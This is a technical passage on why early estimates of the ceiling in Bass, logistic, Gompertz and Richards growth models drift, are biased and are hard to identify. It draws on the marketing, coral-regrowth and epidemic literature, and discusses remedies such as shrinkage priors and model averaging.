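Wide uncertainty would do less harm if early estimates of the ceiling were too high as often as too low. For new products, the errors are more regular than that. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, describe three regularities in studies that fit the Bass model, or a similar model with an unknown ceiling, to adoption data:

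- The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation.
- The coefficient of imitation, q, tends to fall as researchers add later observations.
- q also tends to fall as the estimated ceiling rises.

A ceiling close to the latest count would make sense if every series ended with the market nearly full. Otherwise, it suggests that the estimate reflects where the data end rather than where growth ends. The estimates of q and the ceiling trade off as those of k and the ceiling did in the yeast readings, because q plays much the same role in the Bass model as the growth rate k does in the logistic.

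The estimates for CT scanners show all three regularities. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and refitted it as each series grew. With 11 half-yearly observations of CT scanners, the estimated ceiling was 29.5% of the population studied and q was 0.62. That fit put adoption at the time at about 24%, or about four fifths of the ceiling. With 18 observations, the estimated ceiling was 40.9% and q was 0.37. According to the later fits, adoption had passed the first ceiling within three observations of the first fit.

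### Drift without a wrong model

Van den Bulte and Lilien measured this drift in twelve innovations. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by 10% and the coefficient of innovation, p, rose by 15%. If those rates held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 43%, q would fall by more than half and p would nearly triple.

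An incomplete model could cause such a drift. If the population grows or prices fall, for example, the true ceiling rises over time, and a model with a fixed ceiling can match that rise only if its estimate is revised upward. To test whether estimates also drift when the model is complete, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated adoption data from the Bass model, added noise and fitted the same model by nonlinear least squares to longer and longer windows. The estimates drifted about as much as they had for the real innovations.

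The simulated estimates were also biased. In situations typical of marketing, the estimates of the ceiling and p could each be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations and how far the last observation lay below the true ceiling. As a series grows, it gains observations and gets closer to its ceiling, so the bias shrinks. The estimated ceiling therefore rises even though the true one stays the same.

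A hypothetical product shows how errors of this size affect a forecast. Suppose 100,000 people will eventually buy it, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 per year. Sales then peak after 9.0 years at about 10,500 a year. An early fit with a ceiling of 80,000, p = 0.008 and q = 0.52 puts the peak after 7.9 years at about 10,700 a year. The errors in the ceiling and q nearly cancel in the height of the peak, but not in later sales. In year 15, actual sales are about 3,000 a year, while the forecast is about 1,000.

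In *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, Heeler and Hustad (1980) applied the Bass model internationally and found that it systematically predicted that sales would peak too early. Its estimates were also unstable when data were limited.

Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute both the bias and the drift to ill-conditioning, which means that the data are not rich enough for such a complex model, so p, q and the ceiling are hard to identify in practice. For six innovations, they tried to cure the drift by adding free parameters that might capture whatever the Bass model had left out, but the estimates drifted more. Ill-conditioning may explain this, because an extra parameter gives the model another way to account for the same slowdown, which makes the parameters even harder to tell apart.

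The simulation is stronger evidence than the six innovations, because its fitted model was correct by construction. For the six innovations, the simple model may have left something out. Extra parameters could have corrected a real omission and still increased the drift by making estimation harder.

### What happens when forecasters drop failed fits

Estimated ceilings can also be too low because of how forecasters handle failed fits. The figures below illustrate this using the invented example of four readings with 5% noise, taken up to 12% maturity. They come from an approximation that is linear in 1/L, not from published results.

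The only sign of the ceiling in the readings is a slight downward bend. Across 100 such series that differ only in their noise, the noise would exaggerate the bend in about 50, making the fitted ceiling too low. In the other 50, it would hide some or all of the bend. About 26 of these would still have a finite fitted ceiling, which would be too high. In the remaining 24, the readings would not bend downwards at all, so no finite ceiling would fit best.

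Few forecasters would report an infinite market. If they discard those 24 series as failures, 76 remain, and the estimated ceiling is too low in 50 of them, or about two thirds. The median of the remaining estimates is 30% below the true ceiling. With all 100 series included, the estimates were as likely to be too high as too low.

Small errors can move a series from one group to another. Suppose the first three readings lie exactly on the true curve. If the last reading is 5% too low, the fitted ceiling is a little over half the true one. If it is 5% too high, the fitted ceiling is more than four times the true one. If it is 7% too high, the fit has no ceiling.

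The effect depends on both maturity and noise:

| Maturity at last reading | Noise | Fits with no finite ceiling | Share of the other fits that are too low | Median of the other fits, relative to the true ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 24% | 66% | 0.70 |
| 12% | 10% | 36% | 78% | 0.43 |
| 27% | 5% | 1% | 51% | 0.99 |
| 27% | 10% | 12% | 57% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 1.00 |

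Fits of the Bass model can also fail. Marković and Jukić's *On parameter estimation in the Bass model by nonlinear least squares fitting* shows that for some data no least-squares estimate exists. A program may still return a number, which the forecaster has to decide whether to believe. Mitra's (2019) literature review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovative Products Using the Bass Model*, reports that a study of irrigation pumps in Kenya produced an absurd estimate of the market.

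Forecasters who keep such fits can overestimate the ceiling instead, as probably happened in the simulated epidemic that Karami and colleagues studied. A few enormous estimates can also pull the average above the true value even when most are too low.

Selection cannot fully explain the bias in product forecasts. In the example, the bias from selection has almost vanished by the inflection point, but the fitted ceiling for CT scanners kept rising well after sales had peaked.

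### When the ceiling drifts down

Adding data does not always raise the estimated ceiling. In Bemmaor and Lee's twelve series it rose in seven and fell in five between the shortest window and the longest. These six moved the most:

| Innovation | Observations | Estimated ceiling, share of population | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 11 to 18 half-years | 29.5% to 40.9% | 0.62 to 0.37 |
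| Clothes dryers | 25 to 29 years | 22.9% to 27.8% | 0.43 to 0.35 |
| Compulsory schooling | 10 to 14 four-year periods | 83% to 100% | 0.73 to 0.53 |
| Tetracycline | 10 to 17 months | 77.7% to 87.6% | 0.32 to 0.21 |
| Ultrasound | 11 to 14 years | 100% to 80.1% | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Air conditioners | 32 to 35 years | 28.6% to 22.5% | 0.27 to 0.37 |

In all twelve series, q moved in the opposite direction to the ceiling, so this trade-off is more dependable than the upward drift.

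Bemmaor and Lee attribute the direction of the error in the estimated ceiling to the skew of the adoption curve, meaning how its rise compares with its decline. The Bass model allows only a limited range of shapes, so sales after the peak may not follow the fitted curve. The next fit needs a higher ceiling if sales stay above that curve, and a lower one if they fall below it.

To vary the skew, they used a model in which people differ in their propensity to buy. The share of eventual adopters who have bought by time t is

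F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α

When α = 1, this is the Bass model, with b = p + q and β = q/p. Other values of α change the skew. When Bemmaor and Lee fitted the Bass model to data simulated from this model, the estimated ceiling drifted up or down depending on the direction of the skew.

With the correct model, the estimated ceiling drifted up and q drifted down, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. Skew can therefore add to the upward drift or outweigh it. A forecaster who multiplied every early ceiling by 1.25 to correct a 20% underestimate would have made the first ultrasound estimate worse, since it was already 100%.

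The parameter estimates of the model with the extra parameter sometimes drifted much more than those of the Bass model, even when the extra-parameter model had generated the data. But in the simulations it forecast better than the Bass model up to three periods ahead. Its estimates can drift without spoiling a short forecast because their errors partly offset one another over the next few periods.

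For the real innovations, Bemmaor and Lee report that its advantage held one period ahead, but that its forecasts then deteriorated faster than those of the Bass model. Its mean absolute error was 4.65 against 5.05 one period ahead, and 7.51 against 6.43 three periods ahead. These averages mix series with very different units and depend heavily on a few of them. At three periods ahead, the flexible model was more accurate in six of the nine series that were long enough to test. It lost on average mainly because of one series on hybrid corn, where its error was 15.9 against 3.3. (Choosing between families of curves is a subject of "Why computed intervals are often too narrow".)

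### How much data researchers have asked for

Bass estimated his model by ordinary regression, with each period's sales depending on the number of earlier adopters and its square. This gave no standard errors for p, q or the ceiling. Schmittlein and Mahajan (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, supplied approximate standard errors and a way to calculate the sample size needed for a forecast of given accuracy. On data for eight innovations, their method was better than the regression at fitting the data and forecasting the next period.

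Their method assumes that each person's adoption date is an independent random draw from the same distribution. For a product with 40,000 buyers in a year, chance alone would then change annual sales by only about 200, or 0.5%. A recession or a price cut can change them by far more. According to Mitra, Srinivasan and Mason objected in 1986 that this made the standard errors too small. They proposed nonlinear least squares, with an error term for sales that also covers omitted influences and faults in the model. Nonlinear least squares gave more realistic standard errors and became the usual choice, but Van den Bulte and Lilien later found the bias in this method.

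Estimates can be biased even when the data cover the complete curve. Peers (2011), in *Econometric Advances in Diffusion Models*, fitted noise-free Bass curves that had already reached their ceiling. Nonlinear least squares recovered the parameters exactly at every frequency of observation. Bass's regression, applied to annual data, estimated the ceiling closely but overestimated p and underestimated q, because it assumes that only buyers from earlier years influence this year's sales. With noisy data, every method could be biased. A difference in q between two studies may therefore be due to the estimation method or the frequency of the data.

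Researchers have often expressed the minimum data requirement in years. Mitra credits Heeler and Hustad with a minimum of ten years of annual data and, at second hand, Srinivasan and Mason with eight. But the number of years is a poor guide to how mature a market is. ITC's e-Choupal, an internet service for Indian farmers, saturated its market within seven years, before even eight years of data could exist. For air conditioners, the first ten years of data would have ended about two decades before the peak.

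Mitra also traces a more useful requirement to both pairs of researchers, that the data include the peak in sales. Fok and Franses (2005) followed it in *Modeling the diffusion of scientific publications*, which fitted Bass-type curves to the citations of articles in two econometrics journals. Citations usually peaked five to seven years after publication, so they left out articles published after 1995, which had only a few years of data. They also left out articles with fewer than ten citations. Both choices are reasonable in a study of past citations, but a forecaster cannot wait for a new article's citations to peak or know whether it will be cited ten times.

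Mahajan, Muller and Bass concluded in 1990 that by the time there are enough observations for reliable estimates, it is too late to use them for forecasting. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* similarly say that anyone who knows the peak does not need the model. There can be little time to forecast between takeoff and peak. Mitra reports that growth at Grameenphone, a mobile operator in Bangladesh, took off in year nine and peaked in year ten.

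The estimated ceiling can still change substantially after the peak is in the data. In all twelve of Bemmaor and Lee's series, even the shortest window extended beyond the actual peak, yet in half of them the estimate moved by more than a tenth as the window lengthened, including a 39% rise for CT scanners.

### A limit for every unbiased method

Better estimation can solve only part of the problem. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) calculated how much a forecaster can learn about the ceiling given the randomness in the Bass model. They assumed the forecaster sees the exact time of every purchase and already knows q and the initial rate of purchases by innovators.

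The argument resembles the one for early readings of a logistic curve. When j people have bought, a 1% higher ceiling L raises the rate of new purchases by only about j/L per cent. The waiting time until the next purchase is random, so a single one reveals little about the rate. Adding up the squared sensitivities for the first n purchases gives about n³/(3L²), and the relative standard error of the ceiling is therefore at least about

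√3 × L / n^(3/2)

The standard error falls to around 100% when n, the number of buyers so far, is of the order of L^(2/3), where L is the size of the market. In a market of a million, that is about 10,000 buyers, or 1% of the market. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take about 67,000 buyers.

Reaching L^(2/3) buyers can take a long time, even though it sounds early. If nearly all adoption comes from imitation, the number of buyers grows exponentially from the first one, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. The logarithm of L^(2/3) is two thirds of the logarithm of L, so the market reaches L^(2/3) buyers about two thirds of the way to the peak in sales. Baek and colleagues prove this for large markets.

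Products with more innovators reach the theoretical minimum sooner. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 in a market of a million, about 10,000 people buy in the first year, and adoption peaks in the ninth. Such a product meets the minimum almost at once, and the greater risks to the forecast are recessions, price changes and reporting errors. The calculation leaves these out, so it is a best case, and an estimate that meets the minimum can still be unreliable.

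Baek and colleagues conclude that the instability which earlier researchers had blamed on their estimators is fundamental. Their theorem explains why early ceilings vary so much, though not why they tend to be too low. It also applies only to unbiased estimators, which on average give the true ceiling whatever that is. A forecaster who has outside evidence about the size of the market can do better by pulling the estimate towards it, and Baek and colleagues used such an approach to forecast COVID-19 in American counties. (Priors from earlier products are a subject of "Using evidence from outside the series".)

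In *Evolutionary Estimation of Macro-Level Diffusion Models Using Genetic Algorithms*, Venkatesan, Krishnan and Kumar (2004) tried to improve the search for parameter values. Their genetic algorithm starts with many candidate values, keeps those that fit best and recombines them. When they had only sales from before the peak, it forecast sales of real products better than the usual nonlinear least squares and several Bayesian and filtering methods. With data from after the peak, they report that its estimates were free of the bias and drift that affected nonlinear least squares.

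Some of this gain probably came from fixing failed searches. With data up to the peak, the usual nonlinear least squares could find estimates once Venkatesan and colleagues started its search from the values the genetic algorithm had found. But two methods that minimise the same squared errors and both reach the minimum must return the same ceiling, including any bias. Any remaining difference would have to come from something else, such as the range of values each search allows, which can act like a prior.

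In their 2026 survey, Langrené and colleagues repeat Mitra's complaint that marketers lack timely estimates, and recommend genetic algorithms and similar methods when early data are scarce. They write that these methods ensure the "robustness and global validity" of the forecast, which is too strong a claim because the best-fitting curve can still be wrong. In the example with four readings, an algorithm that always found the best fit would still find no ceiling in about a quarter of the series.

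## What extra parameters do to the forecast

Apart from Bemmaor and Lee's flexible diffusion model and the generalised curve in the simulated epidemic, most of the forecasts so far have assumed a slowdown of fixed shape. In the logistic curve, the relative growth rate falls in a straight line as the total rises. Real growth often departs from this pattern, so modellers have changed the shape of the slowdown, usually by adding a parameter. An extended logistic model can fit more series, but early in a series the added parameter has to be estimated from the same slight bend as the ceiling.

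### Changing the brake

The Gompertz model has as many parameters as the logistic but a different brake:

y' = a y ln(L/y)

The proportional growth rate falls by the same amount each time the quantity doubles, so growth never has a steady exponential phase. The rate is 6.9a when the quantity is at 0.1% of its ceiling L, 4.6a at 1% and 2.3a at 10%, where a sets how quickly growth slows. The parameter a is hard to estimate separately from L. Epidemiologists often write the model as y' = r e^(−at) y and calculate the ceiling from the other parameters as L = y(0) exp(r/a). If r/a is 7.5, a 1% error in a changes the ceiling by about 7.5%.

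Richards' model adds an exponent v to the logistic:

y' = k y [1 − (y/L)^v]

With v = 1 this is the logistic. A smaller v makes growth slow earlier, and a larger v makes it slow later. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* describes the extreme case, where a very large exponent keeps growth exponential until it hits the ceiling. The effects of the exponent and the growth rate k are easily confused. At 1% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is 1% below k if v = 1, but 32% below k if v = 0.25, so with a small exponent the observed growth may never be as fast as k. *Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery* (2024) therefore divides the right-hand side by v. Growth rates from fits with different exponents can't be meaningfully compared without that factor, which also makes the model turn into the Gompertz as v approaches zero.

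The generalised logistic growth model, already used above for the simulated epidemic, changes the early growth instead:

y' = r y^p (1 − y/L)

When the exponent p is below 1, a quantity far below its ceiling eventually grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1−p)), which is t⁵ for p = 0.8. A falling proportional growth rate can therefore come from either p or an approaching ceiling. p also trades off against r. At 1,000 cases, lowering p from 1 to 0.95 cuts growth by 29%, which a higher r can offset.

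Other models let the ceiling move. In Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, the limit itself rises along an S-curve, as new technologies lift it. One way to write this is

y' = k y (1 − y/L(t)), with L(t) = L₁ + L₂/(1 + exp(−k₂(t − t₂)))

Meyer and Ausubel applied their model to the populations of England and Japan, where one change in the ceiling appeared to fit the history. The time-varying extended logistic also replaces the fixed ceiling with a function of time. Trappey and Wu (2008) tested it on products with short lifecycles in *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models*.

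That function needs a restricted form. Solving the equation above for the ceiling gives L(t) = y/(1 − (y'/y)/k), so for any k above the observed growth rates, some L(t) fits the series exactly. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021), on smartphones, uses L(t) = M(1 − exp(−δt)), which rises towards a final level M. While δt is small, L(t) is approximately Mδt, so early sales can determine at best the product of M and δ. A large market that opens slowly can therefore produce nearly the same early sales as a small one that opens quickly.

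### The same peak, different ceilings

The inflection point falls at a different maturity, y/L, in each model. Growth per unit of time is greatest where its derivative with respect to y is zero. For the Gompertz model, this gives ln(L/y) = 1, so the peak comes at a maturity of 1/e. For Richards' model, the condition is (1 + v)(y/L)^v = 1, so the peak comes at (1 + v)^(−1/v). For the generalised model, the condition is p = (1 + p)y/L, so the peak comes at p/(1 + p).

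Suppose that new units per period have clearly peaked, when the running total stood at 100. The ceiling then depends on the model:

| Model | Maturity at the inflection point | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Richards, v = 2 | 58% | 173 |
| Logistic | 50% | 200 |
| Generalised, p = 0.84 | 46% | 219 |
| Richards, v = 0.34 | 42% | 236 |
| Gompertz | 37% | 272 |
| Generalised, p = 0.5 | 33% | 300 |

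This spread comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from noise. Even a forecaster who knows the peak exactly has to decide how much growth will follow it, and half of the total growth remains at the peak only if the curve is symmetric.

The choice of model matters far more before the peak. The four early readings in the invented example lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. A Gompertz curve can pass within 0.5% of all four, well within their 5% noise, but its ceiling is about three trillion. Two units of time after the true inflection point, it forecasts 360, while the true value is 88.

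The opposite mistake gives a ceiling that is too low. As a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100 climbs from 0.67 to 11.9, its proportional growth rate falls by 58%. On a logistic curve, the rate falls that far only after more than half the growth is over. A logistic curve with the same proportional growth rates at 0.67 and 11.9 has a ceiling of about 20.

### What a free exponent costs

A forecaster who is unsure of the curve's shape could use Richards' model and estimate the shape parameter v from the data. The effect on the ceiling estimate can be calculated with Fisher information. With L, k and the early level A held constant, the sensitivity of ln y to v near the logistic is −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u), where u is maturity. At 12% maturity this is 0.37, three times the sensitivity to ln L. The readings respond to v and L in similar ways, so estimating v as well removes most of the information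 they gave about the ceiling.

The table shows the cost in the invented example, where the true curve is logistic.

| Maturity at last reading | Standard error of ln L, v fixed at 1 | Standard error of ln L, v estimated | Standard error of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.41 | 19 | 8.7 |
| 27% | 0.43 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 73% | 0.083 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.18 |

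The largest figures are too big for the linear approximation to be accurate, so they show only that the readings barely constrain the parameters. At the inflection point, the 95% range for the ceiling extends by a factor of 3.7 in each direction, compared with 1.4 for the logistic. Even near the plateau, the exponent is known only to within about 0.18.

### Coral that had already regrown

Extra parameters can make a model's parameters hard to estimate even when the data cover the whole curve. In *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* (2022), Matthew Simpson and colleagues fitted the three standard models to data on hard coral regrowing after a disturbance. The logistic model had no identifiability problems with data of this kind, but the Gompertz and Richards models were not practically identifiable.

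A seemingly minor decision about how to treat the initial coral density greatly changed the estimated time scale of regrowth. It was 625 days when the researchers estimated the initial density along with the other Gompertz parameters, and 1,429 days when they followed the more usual practice of ignoring the uncertainty in that density.

Simpson and Maclaren (2024), in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*, report a Richards fit to one reef near Lady Musgrave Island, off Australia. Coral cover there took more than a decade to recover from a few per cent of the area to about 80%. The table compares their estimates with the logistic values that Sharp and colleagues used, which appear to come from the same reef.

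| Parameter | Logistic estimate | Richards estimate | Richards, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate k, per day | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | 0.0021 to 0.020 |
| Exponent v | 1 (fixed) | 0.34 | 0.13 to 1.28 |
| Initial cover, % of area | 0.72 | 0.092 | 0.0001 to 1.03 |
| Ceiling L, % of area | 79.7 | 81.7 | 78.5 to 85.6 |

Simpson and Maclaren classify only the growth rate as unidentified, because its likelihood is nearly flat. But the interval for the exponent also spans a factor of ten, and the interval for the initial cover spans a factor of ten thousand. The ceiling is known to within about 5%, because the reef had reached it.

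The trade-off between the growth rate k and the exponent v also comes from the plateau data. Close to the ceiling, Richards' equation becomes y' ≈ k v (L − y), so data from the final approach can pin down the product of k and v but not their separate values. Although each varies about tenfold, the lowest growth rate times the highest exponent is 0.0027, and the highest growth rate times the lowest exponent is 0.0026.

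This is a serious failure for an ecologist who wants to know how fast coral regrows, but it would not have hurt a forecast of the final cover. Someone forecasting from early data has the opposite problem. The data do not yet include the plateau, so the estimated ceiling shifts to fit whatever the exponent does not explain.

The Gompertz model fails on this reef but can work on other data. *In silico modeling of directed differentiation of induced pluripotent stem cells* found finite confidence intervals for every parameter it estimated in a Gompertz model of cell growth. For the reef, *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) favours the logistic or Richards model over the Gompertz, although coral researchers use the Gompertz widely. This agrees with the interval for v, which includes the logistic value of 1 but not the Gompertz limit of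 0.

### Mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola

Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*. They found all six growth models they examined structurally identifiable from new cases, though a model that tracks stages of infection also needed a known population size. They then fitted five of the models to mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola data, and concluded from simulations that these were practically identifiable too.

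Three of the five have an explicit ceiling. The generalised Richards model combines the two exponents, as y' = r y^p [1 − (y/L)^v].

| Model | Mpox ceiling | COVID-19 ceiling | Ebola ceiling | Mean squared error, mpox | Mean squared error, Ebola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised logistic | 29,000 | 200,000 | 11,000 | 17,200 | 1,930 |
| Richards | 29,000 | 190,000 | 11,000 | 7,700 | 2,320 |
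| Generalised Richards | 31,000 | 210,000 | 13,000 | 22,000 | 5,670 |

The ceilings agree fairly well, as expected once an epidemic has passed its peak. The generalised Richards model contains the other two as special cases, with v = 1 or p = 1, so its best possible fit cannot have a larger error than theirs. But the fit obtained has a larger error for both mpox and Ebola, which suggests that the fitting program did not find the best values. An extra parameter makes those values harder to find, so in practice it can make even the fit worse.

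Liyanage and colleagues chose the best model for each disease by the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They selected Richards for mpox, the generalised logistic for Ebola and the generalised Richards for COVID-19. The COVID-19 choice is doubtful. The generalised Richards model's mean squared error was more than twice that of either of the other two models in the table. The reported scores and errors are consistent only if this model was fitted to about 90 observations and the others to about 100, and scores based on different numbers of observations are not comparable.

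One study tested practical identifiability, which is whether a model's parameters can be estimated reliably from noisy data. It generated 1,000 artificial data sets from each fitted curve, at noise levels labelled 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and refitted the model to each set. It classed a parameter as strongly identifiable if the average error was no larger than the noise, and weakly identifiable if the error was larger than the noise but no more than ten times as large. For the Richards model of mpox at 20% noise, the interval for the ceiling ran from 28,998 to 29,002 cases.

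The reported interval is implausibly narrow. If about thirty weekly counts each had an independent error of 20%, even their total would be uncertain by several per cent, or more than a thousand cases. Errors of 0.2 cases per week would give an interval of about the reported width, so the simulated noise was probably that small. If so, the simulations show that the model can be recovered from almost perfect data covering the epidemic, which is close to what structural identifiability already guarantees.

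### Why structural identifiability does not rescue an early forecast

*Think before you fit* calls structural identifiability a minimum requirement. It assumes noise-free data, from which a curve's derivatives can be calculated over any interval, however short. Liyanage and colleagues rely on this when they derive an equation linking new cases to their rates of change and identify the parameters from its coefficients. The argument holds even if the data stop far below the ceiling.

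In practice, forecasters have to estimate those derivatives from differences between noisy readings. They estimate a logistic ceiling from the bend in ln y, which in the four-reading example appears as second differences of −0.019 and −0.048. With 5% noise in each reading, a second difference has a standard deviation of 0.12. Estimating v as well requires the change in the bend, which is a third difference of −0.029 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Readings would have to be accurate to about 0.13% to reduce the standard error of ln L from 19 to 0.5.

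A model can also fail the structural test and still forecast well. Simpson and Maclaren add a loss rate d to the logistic, for example for harvesting:

y' = λ y (1 − y/K) − d y

This is still a logistic curve, with growth rate λ − d and ceiling K(1 − d/λ). Infinitely many combinations of λ, d and K give the same curve, so no data can separate them. In a simulation with K = 100, the 95% interval for K ran from 74 to 200, the upper limit of the search. But growth ends at the ceiling, not at K. The ceiling was 80, and the data can determine it because it is a property of the curve. A forecaster should therefore check whether the forecast depends on an unidentified parameter before worrying about it.

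### A simple model or a flexible one

The logistic has the advantage of a fixed shape, so no data are needed to estimate it. At the inflection point, its standard error for ln L is a quarter of the Richards model's, and earlier the advantage is larger. A slightly wrong curve can forecast better than the right one if its parameters are much easier to estimate. Estimates from the diffusion models with an added skew parameter drifted even when the model was correct, which is another reason to be cautious about extra parameters. Simpson, Walker and colleagues, in *Profile likelihood-based parameter and predictive interval analysis guides model choice*, found that a simple and a more complicated model of coral regrowth predicted similarly well.

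The logistic's small standard error is valid only if growth is logistic. If growth follows a Gompertz curve, measuring the peak more precisely only makes the forecaster more confident in a ceiling that is too low. A flexible model gives wider intervals because they include uncertainty about the curve's shape.

An added parameter can also improve the forecast when it describes something the data show clearly. Some products sell well at first, slow down and then take off. According to the review *Forecasting*, a Bass model forecasts significantly better than the ordinary one if its market grows as knowledge of the product spreads, especially because it can then describe these early slowdowns. *Modeling competition between two pharmaceutical drugs using innovation diffusion models* (2016) likewise argues for treating the market as a process instead of a constant. In Chen's results in *The Test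 of Technological Forecasting Models*, the extended logistic fitted and forecast well, while the Gompertz did better when a suitable upper limit could be found.

The logistic is reasonable for a best estimate from very early data, but its uncertainty interval can't be trusted as stated. Richards' model with a free exponent is hardly usable before the peak.

### Shrinkage priors

Bayesian estimation allows a compromise between using the simple model and estimating the extra parameter freely. The forecaster keeps the parameter but gives it a shrinkage prior, which is centred on the value that reproduces the simple model and makes large departures from it improbable. The estimate moves away from the simple model only if the data contain enough information about the curve's shape.

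For Richards' exponent, the prior could be a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. About 95% of its probability lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which puts the peak between 44% and 54% of the ceiling. In the invented example, the approximate uncertainty in ln L becomes:

| Maturity at last reading | v fixed at 1 | Shrinkage prior on v | v free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.41 | 1.5 | 19 |
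| 27% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.060 |

At 12% maturity, the prior removes nearly all the uncertainty added by the extra parameter. At the inflection point, the interval with the prior is about 70% wider on the log scale than the logistic's, because the shape is not known exactly. Near the plateau, the result approaches that of the free model, because the data constrain v more than the prior does.

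The prior's centre and width are assumptions, and data from before the peak can hardly correct them. If similar quantities have followed Gompertz curves, a prior centred on v = 1 will pull the ceiling in the wrong direction, and a narrow one will make the forecast overconfident, as the logistic does. The forecaster should base the width on how much the shapes of earlier curves varied, and repeat the fit with a wider prior.

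The same approach works for p. If early growth is expected to be nearly exponential, most of the prior probability can be placed just below 1. The approach helps less with a moving ceiling, because the readings contain no information about the size or date of a second rise in the ceiling until that rise begins to affect growth. Until then, the posterior for both is the same as the prior.

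## Why computed intervals are often too narrow

A shrinkage prior lets the shape of the curve vary a little, but the calculation of a credible interval still treats two assumptions as certain. The first is that growth follows some curve in the chosen family, and the second is that the readings scatter around that curve in a specified way, usually independently of one another. If either assumption is wrong, a 95% interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

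### A brake that leaves no trace in the early data

The logistic brake acts from the start, if only faintly. The curves that Sandberg and colleagues describe, which stay exponential up to half their ceiling, have a brake that starts late:

y' = k y × min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The last factor is exactly 1 below L/2, then falls in a straight line to zero at L. Sandberg and colleagues plot these curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four are identical up to 0.25, so no one could use readings below that level to distinguish them.

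A logistic fit to such data would still produce an interval. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and a forecaster takes six readings, one per unit of time (1/k), the last of them at 45. The forecaster allows for 5% noise, but the readings fall exactly on the true curve. In this invented case, the best-fitting logistic has no ceiling, and a likelihood-ratio test at the 95% level rejects every ceiling below about 215. The readings alone show only that the ceiling is above 45. The limit of 215 comes from the assumption that a logistic curve with a lower ceiling would already have bent visibly. More readings below the halfway point would move the limit even further from the true ceiling.

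Perfect data up to the inflection point would not settle the ceiling either, as the comparison of rival models showed. Another set of four curves in the same paper follows one logistic path up to the inflection point, at 0.5, and then slows at different rates. The slopes that Sandberg and colleagues give for the brake imply ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67.

A mixed population can cause this kind of problem without any sudden change in the rules. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion in two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%. In one scenario, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and newly infected people became infectious after one day. In the other, the immunity rates were different and one group had an incubation period of ten days. The two case curves matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly. On day 18, any method that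 used only case counts would have made the same forecast for both, since it had no basis for telling them apart.

Early sales of a new product may be a poor guide to its ceiling if the first buyers differ from later ones, because the ceiling depends mostly on the later buyers. Sandberg and colleagues call the result of fitting a logistic curve to such sales "spurious certainty", since the narrow interval comes from the choice of curve.

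### Choosing the curve that fits best

The obvious remedy is to fit several curves and keep the best one. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested this on simulated series, where they knew the process that generated the data. They collected 29 models recommended in the literature for forecasting technology and divided them into three classes by the timing of the inflection point. They chose among the models by fit and stability.

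Goodness of fit alone was a poor guide to the right model. It was easier to identify a class of plausible models than a single best one, which makes sense because competing curves can match closely before the peak. The classes differ in where the inflection point falls, so choosing the right class is enough to narrow the range of ceilings.

Meade and Islam combined the forecasts of several models, and the combinations tended to be more accurate than the individual models. Combining helps when some curves are too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. It can't correct an error that all the curves share. The result is about forecast accuracy, and a more accurate forecast can still have an interval that is too narrow.

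In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) concluded that no single diffusion model is best for every process and that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones. They also considered short-term forecasts a good indicator of whether a model is appropriate. Such forecasts can show that a model is bad, but they can't confirm a ceiling, as the four early readings showed.

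### Averaging over several curves

Bayesian model averaging extends the weighting of parameter values to whole models. Each model gets a prior probability, and the data update it:

posterior probability of a model ∝ prior probability × evidence

A forecaster who uses only one of several equally well-fitting models understates the uncertainty, as *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (2021) points out. An alternative is to forecast with a mixture of the models' predictive distributions, each weighted by its model's posterior probability. That probability depends on the model's evidence, which is its likelihood averaged over its prior for the parameters. If the models disagree, the mixture is wider than most of the individual forecasts.

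In the invented example, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve both fit the four early readings almost perfectly, but two units of time after the true inflection point the logistic forecasts 88 and the Gompertz 360. If the two models also have equal evidence, their posterior probabilities equal their prior probabilities. With priors of 50% each, the weighted average forecast is 224, a value that neither curve predicts. With priors of 80% for the logistic and 20% for the Gompertz, the average is 142, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of priors.

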